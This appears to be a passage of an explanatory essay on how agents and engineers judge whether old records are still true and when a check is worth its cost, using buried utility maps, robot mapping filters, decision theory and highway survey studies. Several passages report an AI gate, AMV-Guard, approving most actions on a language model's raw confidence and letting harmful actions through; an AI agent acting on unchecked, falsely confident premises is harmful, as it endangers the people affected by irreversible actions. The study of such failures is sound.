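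The survey mapped 160% more line than the records did. If it also found everything in the records, the records covered about 38% of the total. Recorded and surveyed positions agreed to within 2 feet for only 32% of the length that Adebiyi and colleagues analyzed, and they differed by more than 20 feet for about 21%. Digging carefully around a recorded position doesn't protect a pipe that is actually 20 feet away.

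These figures come from one project, so they don't give an error rate for maps in general. *Evaluating Utility Data Reliability* (2024), an earlier case study in South Dakota, used the same measure of length and also found that surveying located much more line than the records showed. The American Public Works Association (APWA, 2026) estimates that a records search identifies 50–60% of underground facilities, which is better than 38% but still misses 40–50% of them.

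Some of the missing length may be abandoned lines, since one-call marks cover only active ones, according to *Utility Mapping*, a page by Kiwa, which sells surveys. If so, the 160% overstates how many live lines the records missed. But abandoned lines can still cause accidents, because a crew that exposes one may mistake it for the live line and stop looking.

Many of the errors probably date from when the lines were installed. *Best Practices for Utility Management in the Public Right of Way* (2025), an Institute for Transportation study of Iowa by the same three researchers and Jesse Cooper, found that companies often install new lines along roads with little oversight, and that cities, counties and the state manage this work differently. It recommends that Iowa require digital drawings of each line as built.

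In South Dakota, locating failures caused 81 damages to gas lines in 2023 on 103,826 tickets, or 0.78 per thousand, according to the state Public Utilities Commission's *Excavation Damages*. This low rate is consistent with the survey of a South Dakota highway where the records missed most of the buried lines, because the two figures cover different lines and the survey counted every discrepancy, while the commission counted only those that ended in damage. Locators' instruments, potholing and luck keep most errors in the records from causing a strike.

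### The ASCE 38 quality levels

On most maps, a utility line that somebody dug up and measured looks the same as one copied from an old drawing. ASCE 38, a 2002 standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers that was revised in 2022, gives each stretch of line a quality level that indicates how the engineer knows where it is. The underground descriptions below follow the National Academies' *Developing a Guide to Depicting Utility Facilities in Design Plans* (2026) and *Discussion of SUE & ASCE 38*, a presentation by Jeffries, the chair of the society's committee on utility surveys. The last column is an analogy and not part of the standard.

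| Level | How the engineer knows where the line is | Rough equivalent for "this volume serves only the test system" |
|---|---|---|
| D | Records, people's recollections, one-call marks, or signs such as a patch in the road | An old note describes the volume this way |
| C | Records matched to visible features that a surveyor has measured, such as manholes | The volume's name and labels in the live system fit the note |
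| B | A signal from a geophysical instrument that the engineer judges reliable, tied to a survey | A month of traffic shows requests only from the test system |
| A | Exposing the line and measuring it at that point | The live configuration lists every service attached to the volume |

One-call marks belong to level D, the lowest level, together with records. A locator may have used an instrument to place the marks, but an engineer who finds the paint usually can't tell. People often overrate such marks. The National Academies cite a Texas study in which people involved in road projects confused the one-call service with level A or B. They also cite research in which 53% of state transportation departments said they investigated utilities through construction drawings and one-call services.

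An engineer has to assign the level the work reached, even if the plan called for a higher one. To raise a pipe to level C, the engineer may have to lift a manhole cover and see how the pipe connects. If the cover won't come off, the pipe stays at D and, according to Jeffries, the engineer documents the reason. An agent could treat a failed query the same way. If the request for the volume's configuration times out, the agent still has only the old note.

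The levels only rank uncertainty. Jeffries describes the uncertainty as relative and "non-quantifiable", so level B doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The standard requires surveyors to record the position of level B markings to within 0.2 feet horizontally, but the markings themselves can be in the wrong place. Level A normally applies only at the point where someone exposed the line, and the pipe may bend a few feet further on.

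A level also applies to only one project and period, usually until construction is substantially complete. So an engineer who reuses an old level B map for a new project can't simply copy the label.

The trench agent's map is level D under these definitions. A surface scan could provide level B information if a qualified person interpreted the signal and a surveyor recorded the position, and a pothole would provide level A information about one spot. But the agent assumes there is *no* main, and a blank area on a level D map may mean only that nobody looked there. An investigation under ASCE 38 has to include a search for unrecorded lines, and its report should list the areas the crew swept and those it could not. A blank within a swept area is evidence that nothing is there, though an instrument can still miss a pipe.

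*Updated ASCE 38-22 utility engineering standard* (Dahlquist, 2023) reports that Minnesota's transportation department requires a note of the quality level on every plan, even if the project affects no utilities. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could store a similar label with each fact, along with the date and the place or system the agent observed. Without the label, a guess from an earlier session looks the same as something the agent checked.

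## Estimating whether a record is still true

Quality levels rank records by uncertainty but don't give probabilities. The trench agent needs the probability that the record is still true to compare the risk of hitting a main with the cost of checking first. It has to estimate that probability from the record's age, its source and the kind of thing it describes.

### Errors from the start and errors since

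A map of the gas mains under a street is wrong if the surveyor missed a main or if a gas company has laid one since the survey. Only the chance of a new main grows as the map ages, so the agent should estimate the two probabilities separately.

The simplest model of ageing assumes that a fact is equally likely to change in any year, however long it has already lasted. If λ is the yearly rate of change, then after t years:

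P(changed by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

If 0.43% of stretches of street without a gas main get one each year (an invented rate), then over 12 years λt is 0.0043 × 12 = 0.0516. The probability that the street has gained a main since the survey is 1 − exp(−0.0516), or about 5%. Here λ is the rate of all new mains, because the map isn't updated after the survey. If the gas company kept adding its new mains to the map, λ would be the rate of only those it forgot to add.

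Now suppose that a share e of the blank stretches already hid a main on the day of the survey:

P(wrong now) = 1 − (1 − e) × exp(−λt)

If e is 2%, the result after 12 years is 6.9%. If nothing had changed in the street, a new edition copied from the same survey would still be wrong 2% of the time on the day it came out.

That 2% is the share of blank stretches that hide a main, not the share of mains that the surveyor missed. If half of all streets have gas and the surveyor missed 2% of the mains, about 2% of the blank stretches hide one. If 90% of streets have gas, the same miss rate leaves a main under about 15% of the blank stretches, because so few streets have no gas. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of a blank in a district where nearly every street has a main. The trench calculations use the 5% figure, which assumes that the map was right when the surveyor drew it.

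### Why one rate doesn't fit everything

Records of different kinds of objects go out of date at different rates, so a rate that suits gas mains or walls would be badly wrong for parked cars. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) lists hand-set lifetimes for household objects, from 1 day for bread to 10 years for a kitchen counter. If these are average lifetimes, bread that a robot saw a week ago has a 0.1% chance of still being there, and the counter has a 99.8% chance. A single lifetime of 30 days would give 79% for both.

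Some agent software uses a single rate of decay for all records. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a memory that by default halves the confidence assigned to every stored fact every 30 days. Confidence in a 12-year-old street map would have halved 146 times, leaving it close to zero.

Other systems sort facts into types. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) sets a decay rate of zero for facts about who the user is, 0.05 per turn of conversation for the current context, and 0.69 for passing states, which halves their weight every turn. It describes the zero as "a policy decision rather than a measurement". Each retrieval also slows a fact's decay, and ten retrievals cut the rate to about 22% of its starting value. That may be a sensible way to decide what to keep at hand, but an agent that used these weights as probabilities would most trust the facts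 it looked up most often, and looking up a fact doesn't make it more likely to be true.

In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a language model sets how fast each memory ages when storing it. If the model fails, a keyword rule makes notes containing "today" age fast and notes containing "how to" age more slowly. The wording of a note is a weak guide to how long it will stay true, since instructions for a web dashboard may go out of date with the dashboard's next release.

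Facts can also change back. *ERRAND* (2026) models facts handed to an agent, such as whether a program accepts a certain option, as switching away from the recorded value at rate λ and returning at rate μ. If the record was right at the start and nobody has looked since, then:

P(wrong at time t) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t))

Suppose engineers switch a feature off at a rate of 0.1 a day and back on at a rate of 0.3 a day. After a month, a note that the feature is on has a 25% chance of being wrong, and that chance stays the same from then on. A simpler model that ignores the feature being switched back on would give 95%. The simpler model is better for a buried gas main, because gas companies rarely dig mains up again.

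### How the persistence filter works

Robots that revisit a building have to account for both the age of their records and new but unreliable observations. *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) proposed the persistence filter to do this. The filter maintains a probability, called a belief, that a mapped feature such as a chair is still where the robot first saw it.

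The filter needs a prior over how long the feature lasts and two error rates for the detector. The missed-detection rate is the probability that the detector reports nothing when the feature is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports the feature when the feature is absent.

Suppose a warehouse robot maps a pallet. Pallets there stay for 10 days on average, so λ is 0.1 a day. The detector has a missed-detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Between looks, the belief p shrinks to p × exp(−λ × days since the last look). If the robot then looks and detects nothing, the new belief is:

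p × 0.2 / (p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 0.9)

The chance of detecting nothing is 0.2 if the pallet is there and 0.9 if it is gone. After a detection, the calculation instead uses the chances of a detection in those two cases, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Moment | Calculation | Belief that the pallet is there |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, robot maps the pallet | Starting point | 100% |
| Day 5, before looking | exp(−0.5) | 61% |
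| Day 5, detects nothing | 0.61 × 0.2 / (0.61 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.9) | 26% |
| Day 5, looks again and detects it | 0.26 × 0.8 / (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.1) | 73% |
| Day 10, no look since | 0.73 × exp(−0.5) | 44% |

A single failure to detect the pallet doesn't remove it from the map, because the detector fails too often. If the second look had also found nothing, the robot's belief that the pallet was there would have dropped to 7%. That figure assumes independent errors, so it would be too low if a stack of boxes hid the pallet both times. The last row shows that after five days without looking, the robot's latest detection is much weaker evidence that the pallet is still there.

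This short calculation works only for a constant rate. The full filter also handles rates that change over time by keeping a running total over all the moments when the feature could have vanished. Rosen and colleagues give the example of an office that closes overnight, where nothing moves until morning. In another of their priors, the rate starts high and later drops, so anything still in place after a while is probably part of the building.

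They suggest three ways to set a constant rate. A designer can choose how fast the belief should fade, or learn a rate for each class of object from data. If the rate is unknown, the filter can average over a wide range of rates. Suppose the range runs from one change a day to one in 1,000 days. Their formula then gives a newly seen object an 88% chance of lasting its first day, but an object known to have lasted 100 days has a 99.5% chance of lasting another day, because it is probably one that changes slowly. This reasoning requires somebody to have seen the object recently, so the street map's 12 years in a drawer are not evidence that it is still accurate.

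In simulations, Rosen and colleagues compared the filter with believing the latest observation. With the correct prior, the filter's probabilities were closer to the truth throughout. The version for unknown rates was usually closer too, but believing the latest observation did better when the detector rarely erred or the robot seldom returned. Both versions of the filter were clearly better for deciding which features to delete from the map, as they deleted fewer that were still there and missed fewer that had gone.

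### Changing environments since 2025

The original filter can't model a feature's return after it disappears, so it is a poor model of a parking space. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) adds a second filter for features that appear, and learns the rates for both filters from past observations. The trench agent needs the second filter because it relies on something being absent.

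They tested Perpetua on photographs of two views of a university parking lot, taken every five minutes for over 30 days. The score averages the accuracy on occupied and empty spaces, so random guessing scores 0.5. Perpetua scored up to 0.823 on one view and 0.798 on the other, compared with 0.512 and 0.702 for a persistence filter with learned rates. But a variant of the persistence filter that gives extra weight to the latest observation reached 0.813 and 0.792, so most of the improvement didn't require the new method.

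Perpetua's forecasts were weak when observations stopped for long periods. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that falls back on a schedule, either learned from past data or generated by a language model. The researchers simulated a week in which Monday and Friday unexpectedly followed the weekend pattern. The average gap between the predicted probability and the truth was 0.042 with the learned schedule, 0.044 with the generated one, 0.066 for the original Perpetua, and 0.151 for a method that relied on a schedule alone. The researchers also moved objects around a laboratory for three weeks, and a robot found them more often with the new method than with two rival methods. But the objects followed a timetable that the researchers had made up, and objects in an ordinary room may move less regularly.

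Context can be more informative than an object's class. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, point out that a car at a traffic light will probably leave within seconds, while the same car in a parking spot may stay for hours. Their system shows a picture to a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text, and asks for the times by which 25% and 75% of comparable objects would have moved. Those two times determine a Weibull curve, an ageing model in which the rate of change can rise or fall with age:

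P(still there at time t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale. The rate falls with age if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Suppose the model's answers for a parked car are 1 hour and 6 hours. Then k is about 0.88 and s is about 4.1 hours, which leaves an 8% chance that the car is still there after 12 hours. People can be asked the same question. An engineer who can't estimate a yearly rate may still be able to say when a quarter of such records would be out of date.

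Canh and colleagues compared several sources of the starting rate and found that an educated guess at a lifetime can still be far off. Their method, HiPer, finds objects of similar appearance and size in its training data, takes a rate from their histories, and adjusts it as the robot sees whether this object moves. The score below penalizes a method for assigning a low probability to what actually happens, so lower is better.

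| Source of the starting rate | Simulated rooms | Scans of real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking objects | 0.265 | 0.310 |
| Average for the object's label | 0.296 | 0.322 |
| One rate for everything | 0.326 | 0.369 |
| Lifetimes set by hand | 0.545 | 0.521 |

The hand-set lifetimes did worse than using one rate for everything. Wrong labels explain part of this, since the image model recognized the exact type of only about a third of the objects. But even with correct labels, the hand-set lifetimes scored 0.390 in the simulated rooms. They ranked the objects well, so someone setting lifetimes may know that a mug moves more often than a sofa but misjudge how often either moves. However, the simulation put the hand-set lifetimes at a disadvantage because it set rates by how people use an object, not by its class.

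HiPer did worse than the original filter once, on a small set of 26 robot visits to five rooms where somebody rearranged the objects between nearly every pair of visits. The original filter, with one tuned rate, scored 0.427 and HiPer scored 0.498 (lower is better). Detailed histories don't help much when almost anything may have moved. For a new agent with few observed changes, one or two rates fitted to real counts are probably safer than a long table of plausible lifetimes.

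Low confidence in an old record is a reason to check again, but it doesn't show that the record is false. In *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), the robot's trust in an unseen object stops falling at the removal threshold, so the robot doesn't delete the object merely because of its age. *FOCUS* (2026) deals with cases where someone has replaced an object with a similar one. A detector that only checks whether something is there would confirm the old record. Similarly, in software, a server name may still work after someone has pointed it at a different machine.

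### Confidence in an agent's own memory

Language-model agents can state how confident they are in a stored fact, but the number is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. If a calibrated agent gives each of 100 records a 10% chance of being wrong, about 10 of them will be wrong. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping predictions by stated probability, finding the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

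In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a calibration error of 0.319 for raw confidence on 1,240 premises from their phone simulator. They then fitted a statistical model to examples where they knew the right answer. The model used each stored fact's age, the trustworthiness of its source, how many other facts supported or contradicted it, whether it had a link to its origin, and the raw confidence. This reduced the error to 0.082, or to 0.114 with only a tenth of the fitting data.

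A second measure, the Brier score, shows where the gain came from. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. For raw confidence it was also 0.319, the score an agent would get by being certain every time and wrong in about 32% of cases. When the researchers' gate, AMV-Guard, used raw confidence, it approved 99% of actions without a check, and 66% of all cases ended in a harmful action. With fully fitted probabilities, it ordered checks and allowed no harmful actions.

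But the fitted model's Brier score was 0.209, only slightly better than the score of about 0.217 from giving every record the same 32% chance of being wrong. So the fitting mostly removed false certainty and did much less to identify which records were wrong. Removing false certainty is still valuable, because an agent that is always certain never sees a reason to check.

The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the 32% reflects their test design, not how often real memories fail. An agent in another setting needs new examples with known answers. The team refitted the probabilities when it moved the gate to a second simulator, where 7.9% of cases still ended in harm.

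Besides good probabilities, an agent needs a sensible rule for acting on them. In one of the team's tests, a rule based only on a record's freshness never triggered a check and led to harm in 66.4% of the high-stakes cases. Using the fitted probabilities with a rule that ignored the size of the loss led to harm in 64.2%.

### What to store with a record

An agent can make these estimates only if whoever wrote the record stored the necessary details. The examples below are for the note "this volume serves only the test system":

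| Detail | Why the estimate needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Ageing starts when someone last observed the fact | Observed March 3, written down March 5 |
| Source | Some sources make more errors from the start | The hosting provider's live configuration |
| How the source knew | A measurement, a copy and a guess deserve different trust | The agent queried the configuration itself |
| Who can change it | More people with access usually means faster change | Anyone with an administrator account |

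The date a record was written can mislead if used alone. If an agent copies an old note into a new file, the copy looks fresh even though nobody has checked the volume again. The data from Wang and colleagues included a field for the time since the last check, but its value always equaled the record's age, so the model couldn't learn whether a recent check matters.

An agent that knows who can change a fact may not need an ageing model. If only the agent can edit a file and its log contains no edits, the file hasn't changed. If the hosting provider keeps a complete log of configuration changes, the agent can read the entries since March 3 instead of guessing how often the configuration changes.

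Notes also stay accurate longer if they say what someone observed and when, since "the server was idle at 9:00" stays true. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) makes a similar distinction in medical records between a one-time event, such as a dose of epinephrine, and a continuing state, such as a patient's blood pressure. Its system learns how long each kind of fact stays current, but never sets that time below the usual interval between observations, on the grounds that no newer value could have arrived sooner. That is reasonable for managing a database but risky before an irreversible action, because a patient's blood pressure can drop between readings.

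An agent should mark a record as superseded when a newer one replaces it, because models sometimes answer with an obsolete fact even when they have also retrieved its replacement (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*).

### When no rate can be estimated

Often nobody has counted how many similar records went out of date. Even a count of zero may be weak evidence that a record is still true. If someone followed 200 blank stretches of street for a year and none gained a main, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% a year (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, the chance of a new main within 12 years would be 16%.

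Past error rates don't always predict whether a record is still true. A company that moves all its databases to a new provider can make thousands of records wrong in one night, even if each had been accurate for years. Because these records become wrong together, finding one error should lower the agent's trust in the rest. An attacker who alters a record may do so just before the agent uses it, and an average error rate doesn't account for that timing.

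The agent can then work with a range. If the rate for the trench could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2% a year, the chance of a new main after 12 years is between about 1% and 21%. If the agent would make the same choice at both ends, it doesn't need a better estimate. Otherwise, it should treat the premise as unknown and look at the ground or ask someone who knows the street. It should also store the whole range with the record, not a single figure from the middle.

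## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

Whether the trench agent should scan before digging depends on the 5% chance that a gas main lies under the street, the damage a strike would do, the losses from postponing the dig, and the scan's price and error rate. Decision theorists worked out how to combine such figures in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer applied probability and utility theory to sampling problems, such as how many items a buyer should test before accepting a batch. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966.

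### What a scan is worth

A check has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision. If the agent would dig whatever the scan showed, the $500 for the scan would be wasted, even if the scan removed nearly all doubt about the main. The value of information is therefore a difference between two decisions, one made without the check and one made after seeing its result:

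value of a check = expected loss of the best decision now − sum over all results of (probability of the result × expected loss of the best decision after it)

An expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The check is worth doing if its value is greater than the resources it uses plus any delay or damage it causes.

In the street trench, the 5% comes from the map's age and an invented rate at which streets gain mains. A strike costs $100,000, so digging at once has an expected loss of $5,000. Postponing costs $4,000 and is the better choice without a check. The scan is right 95% of the time and has two possible results:

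| Scan result | Probability | Chance of a main afterwards | Best decision | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 | 0.0025 / 0.905 = 0.28% | Dig, with an expected loss of $276 | $250 |
| Alarm | 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 | 0.0475 / 0.095 = 50% | Postpone, for $4,000 | $380 |

The expected loss after scanning is $630, so the scan is worth $4,000 − $630 = $3,370. With the $500 fee, scanning first costs about $1,130, much less than digging or postponing without a scan.

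Half of the alarms are false. Among 10,000 such streets, 500 have a hidden main and the scan flags 475 of them, but it also flags 475 of the 9,500 streets without one. The agent should still postpone after an alarm, because a 50% chance of losing $100,000 is far worse than a certain loss of $4,000.

A perfect check would let the agent postpone only in the 5% of cases where there is a main, for an expected loss of $200. A perfect check is therefore worth $3,800. No other check of this premise can be worth more, so the agent can reject any that costs more than $3,800 without studying its error rates.

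### Why the calculation must allow a change of plan

A programmer might instead score the scan by how much it lowers the expected loss from digging. That score is always zero. Suppose the agent is going to dig regardless. A clear result lowers its expected loss from $5,000 to $276, and an alarm raises it to $50,000. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to:

0.905 × $276 + 0.095 × $50,000 = $5,000

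The same happens with any other numbers, as long as the agent updates its beliefs correctly. Before the scan, the agent expects the result to leave its estimate unchanged on average, and the scan doesn't move the main. Wang and colleagues prove this for any fixed action and any check that leaves the world unchanged. Subtracting the price makes every check's score negative, so an agent that uses this method never checks anything.

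This mistake is easy to build into software that picks a plan before deciding whether to verify it. The calculation has to repeat the comparison between digging and postponing after each result. This also means that a check is worth nothing to an agent that can't stop or change the job.

### How the size of the loss changes the answer

The table below changes only the cost of a strike. The three middle columns give expected losses, including the price of the scan.

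| Cost of a strike | Dig now | Postpone | Scan first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $250 | $4,000 | $750 | Dig |
| $15,000 | $750 | $4,000 | $918 | Dig |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 | $1,005 | Scan |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,130 | Scan |
| $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $4,000 | $3,380 | Scan |
| $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 | $4,500 | Postpone |

If a strike costs less than about $18,500, the agent should dig without checking. If it costs between that and about $1.25 million, the agent should scan. If it costs more, the agent should postpone without scanning.

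Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Let p be the probability that the premise is false, D the cost of declining, c the price of the check, and r its reliability, which is above one half and the same for true and false premises. As the loss L from acting on a false premise grows, the best choice goes from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. The middle range disappears if the check is too expensive. Otherwise it runs from L₁ to L₂, the points where checking first costs the same as acting at once and the same as declining at once:

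L₁ = (c + P(alarm) × D) / (p × r)

L₂ = (P(clear) × D − c) / (p × (1 − r))

For the trench, L₁ is $880 / 0.0475, or about $18,500, and L₂ is $3,120 / 0.0025, or about $1.25 million.

If a strike costs less than $8,000, the scan has no value because digging is the better choice even after an alarm. An alarm means a 50% chance of a strike, so at $8,000 the expected loss from digging is $4,000, the same as the cost of postponing. Above $8,000, the scan's value rises with the cost of a strike because stopping after an alarm avoids a larger expected loss. That value peaks at $3,420 when a strike costs $80,000, where digging and postponing would have the same expected loss without a scan.

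When the possible loss is above $80,000, the agent would postpone without a scan, so the scan helps only by allowing it to dig after a clear result. But the scan misses 5% of mains, which leaves a 0.28% risk after a clear result. The expected cost of that risk grows with the loss and reaches $4,000 when the loss is about $1.45 million. Above that, the agent would postpone even after a clear result, so the scan again has no value.

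A more reliable check is worth buying for larger losses. The $1,200 pothole, which is right 99% of the time, is worth buying for losses up to about $5.1 million. A perfect check that costs less than $3,800 has no upper limit. For a loss as large as the one in Lexington, a clear result from the $500 scan wouldn't be enough to justify digging.

Wang and colleagues also tested how their gate, AMV-Guard, responds to the size of the loss. They ran 500 cases at each of three loss levels, keeping the action and the stored facts the same. The gate required checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It let no harmful actions through in the high-loss cases, but it let them through in 64.2% of the medium-loss cases because it calculated that most checks were not worth running. So if someone enters too low a figure for the loss, the gate can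 skip checks that would have prevented the harm.

### When waiting is worth it

The calculation so far treats $4,000 as the whole cost of postponing. That is right only if the crew abandons the job or knows more when it returns. If it comes back a month later with no new information, it faces the same 5% risk, and the total expected cost is $9,000, compared with $5,000 for digging today.

Environmental economists studied this problem in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in separate work, considered irreversible projects, such as developing a wild area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Developing it now rules out preserving it later, whereas preserving it now leaves both choices open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*,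 restates the argument with two periods. If the planner will learn the true values before the second period, then:

value of keeping the option open = E[max(value if developed, value if preserved)] − max(E[value if developed], E[value if preserved])

E is the average over the possible values. In the first term, the planner learns the values before picking the better use, while in the second the planner must choose by the averages. The difference can't be negative, because a planner who learns more can always make the same choice as one who doesn't. An analysis that ignores this difference favors development too much, which is why Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent.

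Economists call the value of waiting for information before an irreversible action quasi-option value. Its formula has the same structure as the one for a check, but the information comes from waiting. Fisher describes it as a conditional value of information because an agent can use the information only if it hasn't already acted irreversibly. Waiting can have this value even if the agent isn't averse to risk.

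Suppose the trench crew has no scanner, but the gas company will expose all its lines in the street within a month. If there is a main, the crew can then reroute the trench for $10,000. The expected cost of waiting is $4,000 plus 5% of $10,000, or $4,500, which is $500 less than the expected loss from digging today. The information is worth more to a crew that has already decided to wait, because it reduces the expected loss from digging next month by $4,500, from $5,000 to $500.

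Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that the value of keeping the option open differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Fisher's formula puts quasi-option value at $4,500, while the OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the term for the gain over the best immediate choice, which is $500 here. An agent deciding whether to wait should use the $500, because the $4,500 leaves out the cost of postponing.

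Delaying an irreversible action helps only if the agent could learn something by waiting. For example, an agent could detach an old storage volume and keep it for another month before deleting it. If a report still needs the volume, it will visibly fail, and the agent can find out that the volume is in use. If nobody would notice the failure, the agent pays for the extra storage and learns nothing.

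Waiting can also make things worse. The OECD chapter discusses climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming continue, and that warming may itself be irreversible. If the trench is meant to repair a leaking water pipe, and the leak would do more than $500 of damage in a month, the crew in the example should dig today. After the drill hit the main in Lexington, waiting was the dangerous choice for people in the nearby houses.

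There is little evidence on how much this value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation, but affected the result much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. The value was much larger in a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation they implicitly wanted for committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, exceeded 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement.

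### What underground surveys save

Highway departments have tried to measure what they gain by paying for better information about buried lines. They hire engineers to survey a site while the road is being designed, usually to quality level B (an instrument reading) or A (an exposed line). *Cost Savings On Highway Projects Utilizing Subsurface Utility Engineering* (Lew, 2000) studied such projects in Virginia, North Carolina, Ohio and Texas. The University of Toronto studied Canadian projects in 2005. Later studies covered Pennsylvania (Sinha, Thomas and colleagues, 2007, *Subsurface Utility Engineering Manual*) and Louisiana (Mutoni, Zeringue and Wilmot, 2021, *Cost and Time Benefits for Using Subsurface Utility Engineering in Louisiana*).

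| Study | Who paid for it or commissioned it | Projects | Saving per dollar spent on surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lew | Federal Highway Administration | 71 | $4.62 |
| University of Toronto | Ontario Sewer and Watermain Contractors Association, with the university | 9 | $2.05 to $6.59 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Pennsylvania's transportation department and the Federal Highway Administration | 10 | $22.21 |
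| Mutoni and colleagues | Louisiana's transportation department | 3 | $2.73 |

Some of these sponsors had reasons to want a good result. The Federal Highway Administration had promoted the surveys since 1987, nine years before it commissioned Lew's study, and still promotes them on its page *Subsurface Utility Engineering (SUE)*. The Toronto study's sponsor, named in Ontario Construction News' *Empowering safe construction and sound design*, represents contractors, who benefit when a project's owner pays to find the pipes before digging starts. The state departments' interests are more mixed because they pay for the surveys and would want to know if the money was wasted.

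The methods are a bigger problem. Lew estimated many of the savings from past costs and interviews with project managers, utility owners, designers, contractors and the survey engineers. Mutoni and colleagues object that such studies ask people with an interest in the outcome to guess what a project would have cost without a survey. Lew says the projects were selected randomly, but also that the state departments helped choose them. All 71 projects had used surveys, so the average doesn't show what a survey would save on projects that engineers thought didn't need one.

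The figure also depends on how analysts treat the data. A later reanalysis of Lew's data found a saving of $12.23 per dollar, according to GoGeomatics' *Large ROI from subsurface utility engineering (SUE) for highway construction projects*.

Mutoni and colleagues used recorded costs instead of interviews. They found three projects where crews ran into unexpected lines and the department ordered a survey only afterwards. The unexpected lines had cost $1,084,364 and the surveys cost $396,977, which gives the estimated saving of $2.73 per dollar spent on surveys. This method avoids guesswork about the costs, but it assumes that an earlier survey at the same price would have prevented all of those costs. It also counts only projects that had trouble, leaving out those where a survey would have saved nothing.

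In their comparison, 11 surveyed projects finished about 11 days late on average and 203 others about 9 days early. But the surveyed projects were more than eight times as expensive, at $57 million against $7 million, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

These studies are too weak to establish a typical return, but they are reasonable evidence that surveys often save more than they cost on complicated projects. Only 3 of Lew's 71 projects lost money on the survey, so the savings estimates would have to be very biased to reverse the overall result.

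The reported sources of the savings fit the theory better than the ratios do. In the Toronto study, 51% of the savings came from fewer contractors' claims and 31% from moving fewer utility lines. A later Pennsylvania study, which GoGeomatics also describes, included projects without surveys and found a return of $11.39 per dollar. The largest contribution to that return was a 40% reduction in the cost of moving utility lines. If designers know where a pipe is, they can change the plans for a drain or a foundation instead of moving the pipe, so the information changes a decision. The same survey would be worth less after the design was final.

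Sinha and colleagues found that the benefit rose strongly with the complexity of the buried lines and was unrelated to the project's cost. Mutoni and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering surveys for complex projects costing at least $3 million. In their data, simple projects below that amount had no extra costs from utility-related changes to the contract. Since those projects were both small and simple, this doesn't show that size matters independently of complexity.

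An average return also doesn't show whether a check is worth its cost in a particular case. The trench scan returns $6.74 per dollar if a strike costs $100,000. If a strike costs $10,000, the same scan of the same ground lowers the expected loss from $500 to $405 and returns only 19 cents per dollar.

### Calculation or fixed rules

Some organizations avoid these calculations by requiring the same check every time. Lew recommends that states consider surveying every highway project to level A or B, because trying to pick out only the troublesome ones is "risky at best". When Lew wrote, Virginia required surveys on all its highway projects, while engineers in North Carolina and Texas decided case by case. Federal law doesn't require such surveys to follow the American Society of Civil Engineers' specifications, according to a technical brief from the Federal Highway Administration.

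The savings ratios don't show which policy is better. North Carolina and Texas both chose projects case by case, yet North Carolina saved $6.63 per dollar spent on surveys and Texas saved $4.27. Even if selective states consistently had higher ratios, their policy might not be better, because surveying only the most obvious cases raises the return per dollar but can miss savings elsewhere.

Supporters of fixed rules argue that people and machines estimate small probabilities of large losses badly, and that someone in a hurry will choose a convenient number. In the trench example, digging without a scan is best if the chance of a main is below about 0.8%. A foreman who wants to finish today can justify skipping the scan by writing down 0.5% instead of 5%. A supervisor can see whether a crew has dug a pothole but can't easily tell whether its estimate was honest.

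An AI agent can make the same mistake without a motive, as AMV-Guard did when it relied on a language model's raw confidence.

Supporters of calculation can reply that a rough estimate is often enough. With the other trench figures unchanged, scanning is the best choice for any probability between about 0.8% and 38%. Based on the map's age, the probability is plausibly between about 1% and 21%. Scanning is best across that whole range, so the 5% estimate doesn't need to be exact.

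They can also point out that rules, like calculations, rest on estimates. The exemption for shallow digging, for example, relies on an estimate of how deep pipelines are buried. Calculating at least requires people to write their estimates down.

The main objection to fixed rules is wasted effort. Wang and colleagues compared three policies in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps:

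| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 18.95% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Always check | 6.32% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| Calculate the value of each check | 7.89% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

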